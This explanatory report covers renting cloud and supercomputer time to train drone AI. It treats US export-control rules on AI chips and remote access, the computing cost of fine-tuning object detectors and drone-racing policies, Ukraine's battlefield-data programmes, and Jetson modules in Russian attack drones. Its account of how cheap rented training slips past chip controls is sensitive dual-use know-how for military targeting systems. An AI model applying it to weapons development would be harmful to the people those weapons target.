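# Cloud and supercomputer access as a route to AI for drones and other unmanned systems

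## Renting computing power, and what export controls cover

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over a network. The customer sends data and instructions to a data centre, where machines do the work and send back the result. Supercomputers at universities and national laboratories serve researchers in much the same way. Both let people who own no AI chips (processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models) use large numbers of them. Makers of drones and other unmanned systems (aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no crew on board) need such chips mainly to train software for computer vision, which finds and identifies objects in camera images, and autonomous navigation, which chooses a path and follows it.

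The most powerful AI chips fall under American export controls. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses, restricted their sale to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the restrictions, justifies them on the grounds that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons.

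Renting fits badly into this scheme because the chip stays in its building and the customer stays in its own country, so nothing passes through customs. The customer still ends up with the trained model. BIS (2026) acknowledged in a press release of 15 November 2026 that cloud computing had made it easier to reach advanced American computing remotely, including through data centres in third countries.

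### Training, weights and inference

A computer vision model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set their values, a training program runs the model on an image with a known correct answer, measures the error in the output, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole collection of images, usually many times. When the error stops falling, the engineers save the weights to a file. Anyone who has a copy of the file and knows the layout of the calculation can run the model.

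Running a trained model on new input is called inference. A drone that inspects a power line for faults runs inference on its camera frames. The model's weights no longer change, and each frame takes a single pass through the model, which a small onboard chip can handle. Training the model may have taken millions of passes, but it happened on the ground and could have happened in any country.

Most developers start with weights that someone else has trained on a broad collection of images, then continue the training on a smaller collection of their own, such as images of cracked insulators. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs much less computing power than the original training.

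### A rented job from account to result

Developers rent computing power because data centres are expensive to build. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could support AI regulation, points to the upfront cost of these facilities, which for the most advanced models house tens of thousands of AI chips. The usual arrangement is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies machines, storage and a network, and the customer runs whatever software it likes on them. Under software as a service, by contrast, the customer uses a finished program and never controls the machine it runs on.

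Suppose a company that inspects power lines wants to train a fault detector. It opens a cloud account with a name, an e-mail address and a means of payment. Small customers pay by bank card, and large ones negotiate a contract. Providers commonly limit how many AI chips a new account can rent, and raise the limit on request.

The company then picks a type of machine and a region, which determines the country where the machine is located. Servers with eight chips are a common choice for training. A customer with a small job can rent part of a chip, because operators can split each H100, a chip designed by the American company NVIDIA, into as many as seven separate parts. The machine is ready within minutes if the provider has one free.

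The company then uploads its images to storage in the same region as the chips, so that the chips can read them quickly. An engineer logs in over an encrypted connection, installs the training program and starts it. The program splits each batch of images among the eight chips, which exchange their corrections after every step so that they all continue from the same weights. Because of this constant exchange, training on many chips requires a very fast network between them, and a thousand chips scattered across a thousand offices can't replace a cluster.

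The run may last hours or weeks. The program saves the weights at intervals, so a crash loses only the work done since the last save. The engineer tracks the model's falling error remotely, possibly from another continent. The provider can see the bill and how heavily the hardware is being used, but ordinarily not the code or the images. When the run ends, the company downloads the weights and deletes the rented machine, and the charges stop. The provider may rent the same chips to another customer within the hour.

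A research supercomputer differs from a commercial cloud mostly in how users get access. A scientist submits a proposal describing the project's aim and the machine time it needs. Reviewers judge it, and the centre grants the project a budget of hours, often free of charge if the researchers will publish their results. Project members log in to a shared entry machine and submit each job as a short script that states how many computers it needs and for how long. A program called a scheduler manages the queue and starts each job when enough computers are free, based on the job's size, how long it has waited and the share of the project's budget already used. Many centres limit a single job to a day or two, so a long training run is split into a series of jobs, each resuming from the last saved weights.

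After that, the two routes work the same way. Users upload their data, run their jobs and download the results. The proposal does give a supercomputing centre a written account of the purpose before the first job starts, which a cloud provider often lacks. How useful that account is depends on how candid the applicant is, and a proposal to detect small objects in aerial photographs would read much the same whatever the objects were.

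### What crosses the border

The amounts of data sent in the two directions are very unequal. Suppose the power-line company has ten terabytes of images and a connection of one gigabit per second. Ten terabytes is 8 × 10¹³ bits, so the upload takes 80,000 seconds, a little over 22 hours, if the link runs at full speed throughout.

A trained detector with 20 million weights (also called parameters), stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, makes a 40-megabyte file. It downloads over the same link in about a third of a second, and the uploaded data is 250,000 times as large. The upload is not always necessary. A customer who trains on public images can copy them into the data centre directly from the site that hosts them, and a customer who trains in simulation generates the data on the rented machines.

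An H100 draws up to 700 watts and sits in a heavy server. Customs officers can find one, open the box and read the serial number. A 40-megabyte file, by contrast, is about the size of a handful of photographs from a good camera. It travels encrypted and shows no outward sign of how much computing went into it.

### What an export control acts on

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the American rules for dual-use goods. BIS's *Part 732*, the guide to the steps an exporter must follow, lists five facts about a transaction that determine the exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

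Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. An exporter finds the entry that fits the item, then checks the destination on a chart of countries to see whether that combination needs a licence. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

The other facts can override that result. A licence may be required because the recipient is on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which specified exports need permission, or because of the end use, the purpose the item will serve. These controls can apply to EAR99 items too, so an ordinary component may need a licence if it is going into a missile. For advanced AI chips, a licence requirement also covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the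 countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia), wherever the chips are delivered. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere.

All of this applies only if the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, defines that phrase to cover everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods. Foreign-made goods can be covered because they contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations. They can also be covered as direct products of specified American technology, which is how the regulations reach chips made with American tools in Asian factories.

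Finally, the item must be exported, reexported or transferred in-country. BIS defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as a dealer shipping a server from California to Germany. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, such as the German buyer sending the server on to Brazil. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as the buyer selling the server to someone else in Germany.

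The word "transmission" covers software and technical information sent by wire. Under what BIS calls a deemed export, an engineer who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague inside the United States is also treated as having exported it to the colleague's home country. The regulations therefore cover intangible things when one person passes a controlled thing, or a copy of it, to another.

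### Total processing performance

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The measure multiplies operations per second by bit length because a chip can run faster at lower precision. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so both formats give the same product. If a chip supports several formats, the measure uses the highest product.

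NVIDIA lists the standard version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits, both marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a reference page for users of its computing cluster, explains that these figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips certain zeros in the calculation, and that they halve without it. TPP uses the figures without sparsity.

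At 8 bits: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
At 16 bits: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

One H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800, though multiplying the headline figures would give twice that. The chip's 64-bit mode, which scientists use for physics simulations, yields only 67 × 64 = 4,288, so it does not affect the result.

For a group of chips, BIS adds up the individual values. A server with eight H100s comes to roughly 126,700. The American rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which corresponds to about 758 H100s.

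TPP is a rate, like an engine's horsepower, and doesn't measure how long a chip runs. A training job needs a certain total number of operations, and one H100 running for 758 hours performs as many as 758 H100s running for one hour at the same efficiency. Cloud customers pay by the hour, so their bills do reflect running time.

### Rules about items and a rented service

The five facts are awkward to apply to the power-line company's job. The item is a listed chip, but its destination was the data centre, where it arrived months or years before the job. The recipient was the data centre's operator, and the end use at the time of shipment was running a data centre. The tenants who decide what the chip computes came later and may change daily. None of them receives the chip, so on the ordinary reading there is no shipment or transmission that could require a licence, and BIS has long held that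 renting out computing power does not make the provider an exporter.

The law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the problem to the age of the definition of "export". Its drafters had in mind physical shipments and equipment on the owner's premises, and neither describes a customer in Brazil using a machine in Germany.

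Export controls may not restrict the trained weights, even though they cross a border. If the data centre is in the United States, a customer who downloads the weights abroad is exporting them. But a small detector for civil use will usually be EAR99, so it can be exported freely unless the user or use is prohibited. If the data centre is in a third country, the regulations may not cover weights that a foreign customer trains there.

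In January 2025 BIS addressed that second case by creating a list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. A companion provision extended American jurisdiction to such weights when a data centre abroad had produced them on listed chips. The rule was aimed at the largest models and would not have covered a 40-megabyte detector. BIS never enforced it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

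An export control can apply to an item that does not move. When a person in the United States transfers control of certain spacecraft to a foreigner, BIS counts the transfer as an export, even if the spacecraft stays in its orbit. The August 2026 definition of an export has no similar clause for computers, and some members of Congress believe BIS would need a new statute before it could license remote use. In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS continued to license the chip and made the licence depend on whom the data centre will serve.

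## Training a drone's object detector on rented chips

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" and a confidence score. On a drone it can count traffic at a junction or look for a missing hiker. Training a detector to find people and vehicles in aerial photographs is a convenient example of a job for rented chips, because the images, starting weights and training program are all public.

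### Images and labels

The images come from VisDrone, a collection from Tianjin University in China. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team gathered drone footage over 14 Chinese cities and had people draw every box by hand. Each label contains four numbers that define the box and one of ten classes, including pedestrian, bicycle, car, van and bus.

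*VisDrone Dataset*, a guide from Ultralytics, the company that develops the current YOLO detectors, lists 6,471 still images for training, 548 for checking progress during training (the validation set) and 1,610 for a final test. A model can fit the peculiarities of its training images and then do badly on new ones, which only images kept out of training can reveal.

### The starting model

YOLO, short for "you only look once," finds all the objects in a single pass. The current version, YOLO26, comes in five sizes, from 2.4 million to 55.7 million weights. Ultralytics recommends it for new projects while a successor, YOLO27, is in development.

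The program shrinks each image to 640 by 640 pixels. The model then divides the image into three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide, for a total of 8,400 cells. For each cell, it computes a score for every class and the edges of a possible box. The program keeps at most the 300 best candidates.

This design has trouble with the small objects in aerial images. A pedestrian 20 pixels tall in a photograph 1,920 pixels wide is less than 7 pixels tall after the image is shrunk to 640 pixels wide, which is smaller than the finest cell. Under the older training method, a box that small might contain no cell centre, in which case the pedestrian contributed nothing to training. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by treating any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when the program picks which cells to train. A larger input image also helps, but doubling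 the width and height to 1,280 pixels quadruples the computation.

Ultralytics publishes trained weights for all five sizes. It trained each model first on Objects365, a collection of about 600,000 photographs, and then on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes of object. The published models can therefore already find cars and people, mostly as seen from the ground.

### Fine-tuning and testing

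Fine-tuning on VisDrone adapts the model to the view from above. The developer starts the training program with the published weights and the dataset's name, and the rented machine automatically downloads the images, about 2 gigabytes. The example in the Ultralytics guide runs for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). Many developers let the program stop early if results on the validation set no longer improve.

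The usual measure of a detector is average precision. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn one closely enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision, so average precision averages precision over all levels of recall, and then over the classes. COCO's stricter version also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 50 to 95 per cent.

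YOLO26s, the second-smallest model, scores 48.6 per cent on COCO. *uav-traffic-vision*, a portfolio project by the developer betty0, reports that a fine-tuned version scores 22.2 per cent on VisDrone at 640 pixels and 29.1 per cent at 1,024 pixels. For objects under 16 pixels across, the scores were only 7.5 and 11.9 per cent. These figures may be too high, because they come from the validation images, which early stopping normally uses too. The training labels include about 145,000 cars but only 3,200 awning-tricycles, so the model detects rarer vehicles less well.

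Detectors can perform even worse in the field. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an experiment in which detectors lost 40 to 45 per cent of their performance on images closer to real conditions.

### Distillation and quantisation

A drone has far less computing power than a data centre, so developers often shrink the model. In distillation, they train a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). A hand-drawn label gives only the class "van". The teacher's output might put van at 70 per cent and truck at 25 per cent, and this tells the student which objects look alike. The training program minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

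loss = a × difference from the labels + (1 − a) × difference from the teacher's outputs

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. When a is zero, the student needs no labels, because the teacher can process any image. The teacher doesn't have to fit on the drone, so it can be as large as the rented machine allows.

Quantisation stores a model's weights, and usually its intermediate results, with fewer bits. To convert a layer to 8 bits, the program divides each weight by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, the step is 0.5 / 127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.1234 becomes 31, which stands for 0.1220. The rounding error is never more than half a step.

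The 9.5 million weights of YOLO26s take up 38 megabytes at 32 bits each and 9.5 megabytes at 8 bits. Lower-precision numbers also require less memory traffic, and many chips process them faster. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of the family, reports nearly the same accuracy for YOLO26 at 8 bits as at 32.

### Counting the operations

A simple formula gives the computing that a training run needs:

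training operations ≈ 3 × operations in one forward pass × images × passes through the data

A forward pass runs the model on an image once. Training then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because each layer needs one calculation for its weights and another for the signal it passes to the layer before it. Adding the two passes together gives the factor of 3.

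Jocher and colleagues give 20.7 billion operations for one forward pass of YOLO26s at 640 pixels. The figure is slightly low for training because the model then has a second set of output layers, which the count appears to leave out. The company's engineers needed 500 passes over COCO's 118,287 training images to train the model from random weights.

From scratch on COCO: 3 × 20.7 × 10⁹ × 118,287 × 500 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁸

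Fine-tuning on VisDrone: 3 × 20.7 × 10⁹ × 6,471 × 100 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁶

An H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but no training run reaches that peak. The share a run reaches is its utilisation, and 10 per cent is a cautious assumption for a small detector, because the chip often waits while ordinary processors read, decode and distort the next images. Measured training times support this. In *ShadowWolf* (2025), a project on wildlife cameras, a detector with 76 million weights took 1.7 minutes per pass and one with 3 million took 1.5. In *Toward Optimal Adenovirus Detection Using YOLO26* (2026), the second-largest YOLO26 needed 16 times the operations of the smallest but only about twice the training time.

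At 10 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 does about 99 trillion useful operations per second. Training from scratch then takes 10.3 hours, and fine-tuning takes about 7 minutes.

*Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) prices 3,700 chip-hours on large public clouds at up to $40,000, or about $11 an hour. Because this is an upper figure, most customers should pay less.

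| Job | Operations | Hours on one H100 | Cost at $11 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s from scratch on COCO, 500 passes, 640 pixels | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 10.3 | $110 |
| YOLO26x (the largest size), same settings | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 97 | $1,100 |
| YOLO26s fine-tuned on VisDrone, 100 passes, 640 pixels | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.11 | $1.20 |
| YOLO26s fine-tuned on VisDrone, 600 passes, 1,280 pixels | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 | $30 |
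| YOLO26x fine-tuned on VisDrone, 600 passes, 1,280 pixels | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 25 | $280 |

The heavier settings in the last two rows come from advice on the company's user forum, *Standard epochs and imgsz for training YOLO11/YOLOv12 on VisDrone dataset*, where 600 passes is a maximum and early stopping usually ends the run sooner. The 7-minute figure is probably too low, because reading and distorting the images could take longer than the arithmetic. If the job took an hour, it would cost $11.

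Public supercomputers can be cheaper still. *Made in Hungary* (2026) quotes an official price of €1.115 per chip-hour on Komondor, a Hungarian machine. Its chips are A100s, which are one generation older than the H100 and about a third as fast. Training YOLO26s from scratch there would take about 33 hours and cost €36.

A small detector can be fine-tuned on one chip. *SDD-YOLO* (2026), which spots small drones from the ground, was trained on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers. Limits on large clusters therefore can't do much about this kind of work. The threshold in the American rule of November 2026 is about 758 H100s.

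### Large vision models and published weights

Other vision models cost far more to train. DINOv3, from the American company Meta, is a general vision model that turns an image into numbers describing its content. It is trained without labels, and developers can build detectors, classifiers or maps on top of it. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that training the largest version, which has 7 billion weights, took 61,440 H100-hours. That is about 6,000 times the estimate for training YOLO26s from scratch. At $11 an hour it would cost about $680,000, though a customer of that size would negotiate a discount.

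Meta's researchers estimate that the whole project, including experiments and other versions, took roughly 9 million chip-hours, almost 150 times as much as the final run. An organisation developing such a model from scratch would need a large cluster for months.

But Meta published the weights, so others can start from the trained models. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a project that adapted general vision models to recognise British wildlife in pictures from automatic cameras. One full training run with DINOv2, the previous version, took about 44 minutes on a single chip and used 3.8 gigabytes of its memory, little enough for an ordinary gaming card. Six runs with DINOv3 took 6.8 chip-hours in total. These figures exclude the original training, which the models' developers had already done.

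This limits what controls on training hardware can achieve. Stopping an organisation from training the next DINOv3 doesn't affect the copies of the current one it already has. Licences can restrict use. VisDrone, for example, is for academic and research use only, and betty0 notes that this restriction also applies to the fine-tuned weights. But these conditions can be enforced only against someone a court can reach.

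### When a cluster still helps

An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, nearly as many images as the COCO training set. Suppose a road authority wants to train YOLO26x on five million labelled frames for 100 passes at 1,280 pixels. The formula gives 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which would take one H100 about 3,270 hours, or 136 days. If the work divides evenly, 64 chips would finish in a little over two days, and the bill would still be about $36,000. Renting suits this kind of job well because few organisations would buy 64 chips for two days of work.

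Repeated experiments also add to the total computing time. The research behind the $40,000 estimate involved about 1,000 fine-tuning runs averaging 3.7 hours each, which would take five months on one chip or a day and a half on a hundred. Ordinary projects need repeat runs too. In a comment under the Ultralytics guide, one user reports that training on VisDrone kept failing after about 29 passes, even after removing a faulty label, a box with no height. Ultralytics itself chose the settings for the published YOLO26 weights through an automated search over many training runs, which are not included in the table.

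Speed matters most when the model needs frequent retraining. A detector trained on summer images may do badly in snow, with a new camera, or when a new type of vehicle appears. A team that collects images every day will want new weights by the next morning, which for a large model means training on many chips at once. Training a drone to fly by trial and error in simulation takes even more computing power.

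### Why labelled images can be scarcer than chips

Labelling the VisDrone images took far longer than training a detector on them does. *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation and Tiny Object Detection Challenges* (2021) gives an average of 54 labelled objects per training image, or about 350,000 boxes in total. If a person draws one box every ten seconds, that takes about 970 hours, or half a working year. A rented chip can process the same data 100 times over in minutes. The full collection, including video, has 2.6 million boxes.

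Software now does part of the labelling. Jocher and colleagues had a trained model search their training images for objects that the human labellers had missed. It added a box where its confidence exceeded 50 per cent and no existing box overlapped much. On a related model that takes text descriptions of objects, this gave the largest gain of the four changes they tested. IT Business Net's *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026), a company press release, advertises a model that labels images 12 times faster than leading general AI models and at a fraction of the cost. Those are the vendor's own claims, but drawing boxes around common objects is clearly getting cheaper.

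Automatic labelling only helps someone who already has the pictures. A volunteer in a search-and-rescue unit asked in a comment on the VisDrone guide whether the dataset could be filtered for desert scenes. Glenn Jocher of Ultralytics replied that VisDrone was mostly urban and that the unit would have to gather its own desert images. Renting chips doesn't remove the need for those flights. Images are also hard to get for rare events, unusual sensors such as thermal cameras, and places where few people can fly, and war combines all three.

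### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has based its policy on this scarcity. In January 2026 it launched the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure digital environment where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their algorithms (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, built the Dataroom with two ministries, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Companies must apply for access.

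The Dataroom holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, recorded in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, a main purpose is to help interceptor drones recognise Shahed-type attack drones. The ministry announced in June 2026 that over 100 Ukrainian companies were using the Dataroom. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026) notes that public releases do not set out the data rights or commercial terms.

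On 12 March 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could also train drone software on the country's battlefield data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reports that a cabinet resolution provides the legal basis. Fedorov said the data included millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners would train their models without direct access to sensitive information, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

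The foreign agreements since then concern a separate platform, Avengers Labs. Britain became its first foreign partner on 24 August 2026. The platform holds images of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). In September it opened to up to 12 British defence companies, with five million frames that may not leave the protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Denmark followed in November. Denmark and Ukraine will develop models for both their armed forces, but the Danish defence ministry did not say what the models will do or when they will be used (B.T., 2026, *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata*).

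In an ordinary cloud job the customer sends its data to someone else's chips, whereas in Ukraine's scheme developers come to the data and its owner decides who may train on it. This gives Ukraine control that a provider of only computing power lacks, but it leaves open what happens to the weights, which contain what the model learned from the frames. Denariez (2026), in *Ukraine*, points to a short clause in the rules of a British competition that settles who will own what the machines learn from the war.

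Almost all the evidence of results comes from the Ukrainian government. According to defence ministry figures quoted by Antoniuk, systems trained on the Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry also says real-world data has greatly improved the accuracy of target recognition, but gives no test scores. It mentions a Brave1 company that can automate 95 per cent of an interception, without attributing this to the Dataroom. It is therefore hard to separate the data's contribution from that of better drones, cameras and software.

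### The chip on board

A drone's object detector often has to run on the drone itself, because sending video to a data centre and getting bounding boxes back requires a communications link. Miller and Lohn explain that this link adds delay, may drop out and can reveal the operator's position, and that in a war the enemy will try to jam it. A detector on the drone has to work within limits of size, weight, electrical power and memory, and a small drone cannot carry a 700-watt H100 or a battery that could power it.

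In 2023, shrinking a detector to fit a small drone made it much less accurate. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest versions of YOLOv7, an earlier detector. The largest scored about 57 per cent on the COCO benchmark but needed a chip too heavy and power-hungry for a small drone. The smallest needed a sixtieth of the calculations and scored 38.7 per cent. The gap has since narrowed. The smallest YOLO26 has 2.4 million weights and scores 40.9 per cent, and YOLO26s, the next size up, scores 48.6 per cent.

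NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras, can run such models in flight. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for drone images that ran at 24.3 frames per second on a Jetson Orin Nano at 16-bit precision and drew 11.4 watts. At that rate, a drone flying at 30 kilometres per hour moves about 34 centimetres between frames.

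Ukrainian officials say they have found Jetson modules in several Russian weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, an attack drone that it says can search for and select targets on its own. dev.ua's *New Russian V2U drone with AI uses Chinese minicomputer* (2025) identifies the onboard computer as a Leetop A203, a Chinese product built around a Jetson Orin. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* relays a similar claim about the MS001, a version of the Shahed drone. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the service said it had found a Jetson in the new missile and called for tighter sanctions. All these findings come from one side in the war, though the service bases them on Russian weapons it has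 examined.

NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and start-ups, that it does not sell them in Russia, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke American export controls. Enforcement is difficult because the modules are small, cheap and useful for many other things. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* gives a price of $249. The Orin Nano's advertised speed of 40 trillion operations per second at 8 bits gives it a total processing performance of at most 320, about a fiftieth of an H100's and far below the chips that the controls on data centres target.

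Still, every drone needs its own module, and someone has to ship it. A fleet of 10,000 would need about $2.5 million worth of modules at that price, while one set of weights can run on any number of aircraft at no extra cost.

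## Training autonomous flight in simulation

To fly without a pilot, a drone needs software that can estimate its position and motion, detect obstacles, choose a path and set motor speeds. A quadcopter, the common type with four propellers, tips over unless the software constantly corrects the motor speeds, so much of this work has to happen hundreds of times a second.

Conventional software can do all four jobs involved in autonomous flight: interpreting camera images, estimating position, choosing a path and controlling the motors. A Kalman filter estimates position by combining several imperfect measurements, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. A planner computes a path on a map, and a controller adjusts the motors to correct differences between the actual and planned motion. Developers first replaced conventional software with neural networks for interpreting camera images.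 More recently, they have begun using neural networks to choose the path and control the motors as well.

The best-documented examples come from drone racing, in which competitors fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) treats the sport as a stand-in for high-speed navigation with onboard sensors and limited computing power. Racing tests obstacle avoidance less well, since the gates are usually in known places.

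### Reinforcement learning step by step

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It trains a policy, here a small neural network. The policy takes in a list of numbers giving the drone's position, speed and tilt and the location of the next gate, and it outputs a set of commands. The network's weights start out random, so the first flights end in crashes, which is why developers train in simulation.

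Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, set out a typical method from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Their simulator flies 100 drones in parallel and advances each by a hundredth of a second per step. At every step, it computes the forces on each drone from the motor speeds, moves the drone accordingly and awards a reward:

reward = distance gained towards the next gate − 0.001 × speed of rotation

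A drone flying straight at a gate at 10 metres per second gets 0.1 metres closer with each step and earns about 0.1 points. A collision ends the flight and loses the drone 10 points, as many as it earns for 10 metres of progress. A flight without a collision lasts 12 seconds.

After each batch of flights, the training program updates the policy. A second network, called the critic, predicts how much reward a drone will collect from its current situation. If an action led to more reward than the critic predicted, the program changes the policy's weights to make that action more likely in similar situations, and if it led to less, less likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits the size of each update so that a few lucky flights can't undo what the policy has already learned. The drones then fly again with the new policy.

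Ferede and colleagues stopped after 100 million steps, or one million seconds of simulated flight. That is about 11.6 days in the air.

A policy trained this way can exploit details of the simulator that don't match the real aircraft. To prevent this, the Delft team used a technique called domain randomisation. During training, they multiplied quantities such as motor strength and air drag by random factors, so the policy had to work on many slightly different drones.

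The team then tested the policies on a real drone with 3-inch propellers. Without randomisation, the policy passed 46 gates in a 12-second simulated flight but only five to seven in a real one. With random changes of up to 10 per cent, it passed 38 or 39 real gates. Raising the range to 30 per cent slowed the drone slightly, to 37 gates. Another policy, trained on a much wider range of physics, could fly both this drone and a larger one with 5-inch propellers, but passed only 31 gates on the smaller drone.

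### Swift

Swift, built by the University of Zurich and Intel, was the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in head-to-head races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift as an 870-gram quadcopter that carried a stereo camera and a Jetson TX2, an older relative of the Jetson Orin.

Swift mixed learned and conventional parts. Conventional software estimated the drone's motion from camera images and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A neural network found the corners of the gates, and a Kalman filter used the corners to correct the estimate. The policy then chose a total thrust and a rate of rotation, which a standard flight controller converted into motor commands.

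The policy had two layers of 128 units each and about 21,000 weights, compared with 9.5 million in the small object detector YOLO26s. Kaufmann and colleagues trained it with 100 simulated drones for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation with a single RTX 3090 gaming card.

100,000,000 steps / 3,000 seconds ≈ 33,000 steps per second

If each step lasted a hundredth of a second, as in Delft's simulator, the workstation simulated about 333 seconds of flight every second across the 100 drones, or about 3.3 times real time for each drone.

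The neural network accounts for little of this work. One forward pass through the policy takes about 42,000 operations, so the training formula used for the detector gives 1.3 × 10¹³ operations for 100 million steps. Fine-tuning YOLO26s on VisDrone takes about 3,000 times as many. Swift's actual total was higher, because the algorithm reuses each batch of flights and also trains the critic, but simulating the flights probably took most of the 50 minutes. A faster AI chip speeds up the simulation only if the simulator can run on it.

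Kaufmann and colleagues flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds while fixed cameras in the hall recorded its exact position. They used these recordings to model the errors of the simulator and of the drone's own position estimates. They then added the modelled errors to the simulation, instead of randomising its physics, and trained for another 20 million steps, which would take 10 minutes at the earlier rate.

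Three human champions had a week to practise on the track, which had seven gates and a 75-metre lap. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate and two because it was slower.

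These results came from a track where the team had been able to measure and tune its system. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a change in lighting could make Swift fail, and that human pilots could carry on after a crash, which Swift had not been trained to do.

### The Abu Dhabi races

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League took away most of these advantages. The organisers of its April 2025 drone race built the aircraft and the track and banned external tracking. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and inertial sensors. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot* reports that 14 teams reached the final week, competing for a $1 million prize pool.

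Delft won with a system called MonoRace. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports a best time of 16.56 seconds for two laps of the 170-metre course, an average of about 74 kilometres per hour. The top speed was 102 kilometres per hour. At the first such competition, in 2016, the fastest drone reached 0.6 metres per second, or about 2 kilometres per hour.

MonoRace also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The official results list no finishing times for the three champions in their races against it, or for MonoRace in the final. In the heats they finished, human pilots took 19.1 to 24.1 seconds, so the autonomous drone was both faster and more likely to complete the course.

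Its policy had about 10,000 weights, even fewer than Swift's, and controlled the motors directly. It ran 500 times a second on the flight controller, a cheap 480-megahertz chip, while a Jetson Orin NX processed the camera images. An early version kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated, so the team revised the reward to penalize abrupt changes.

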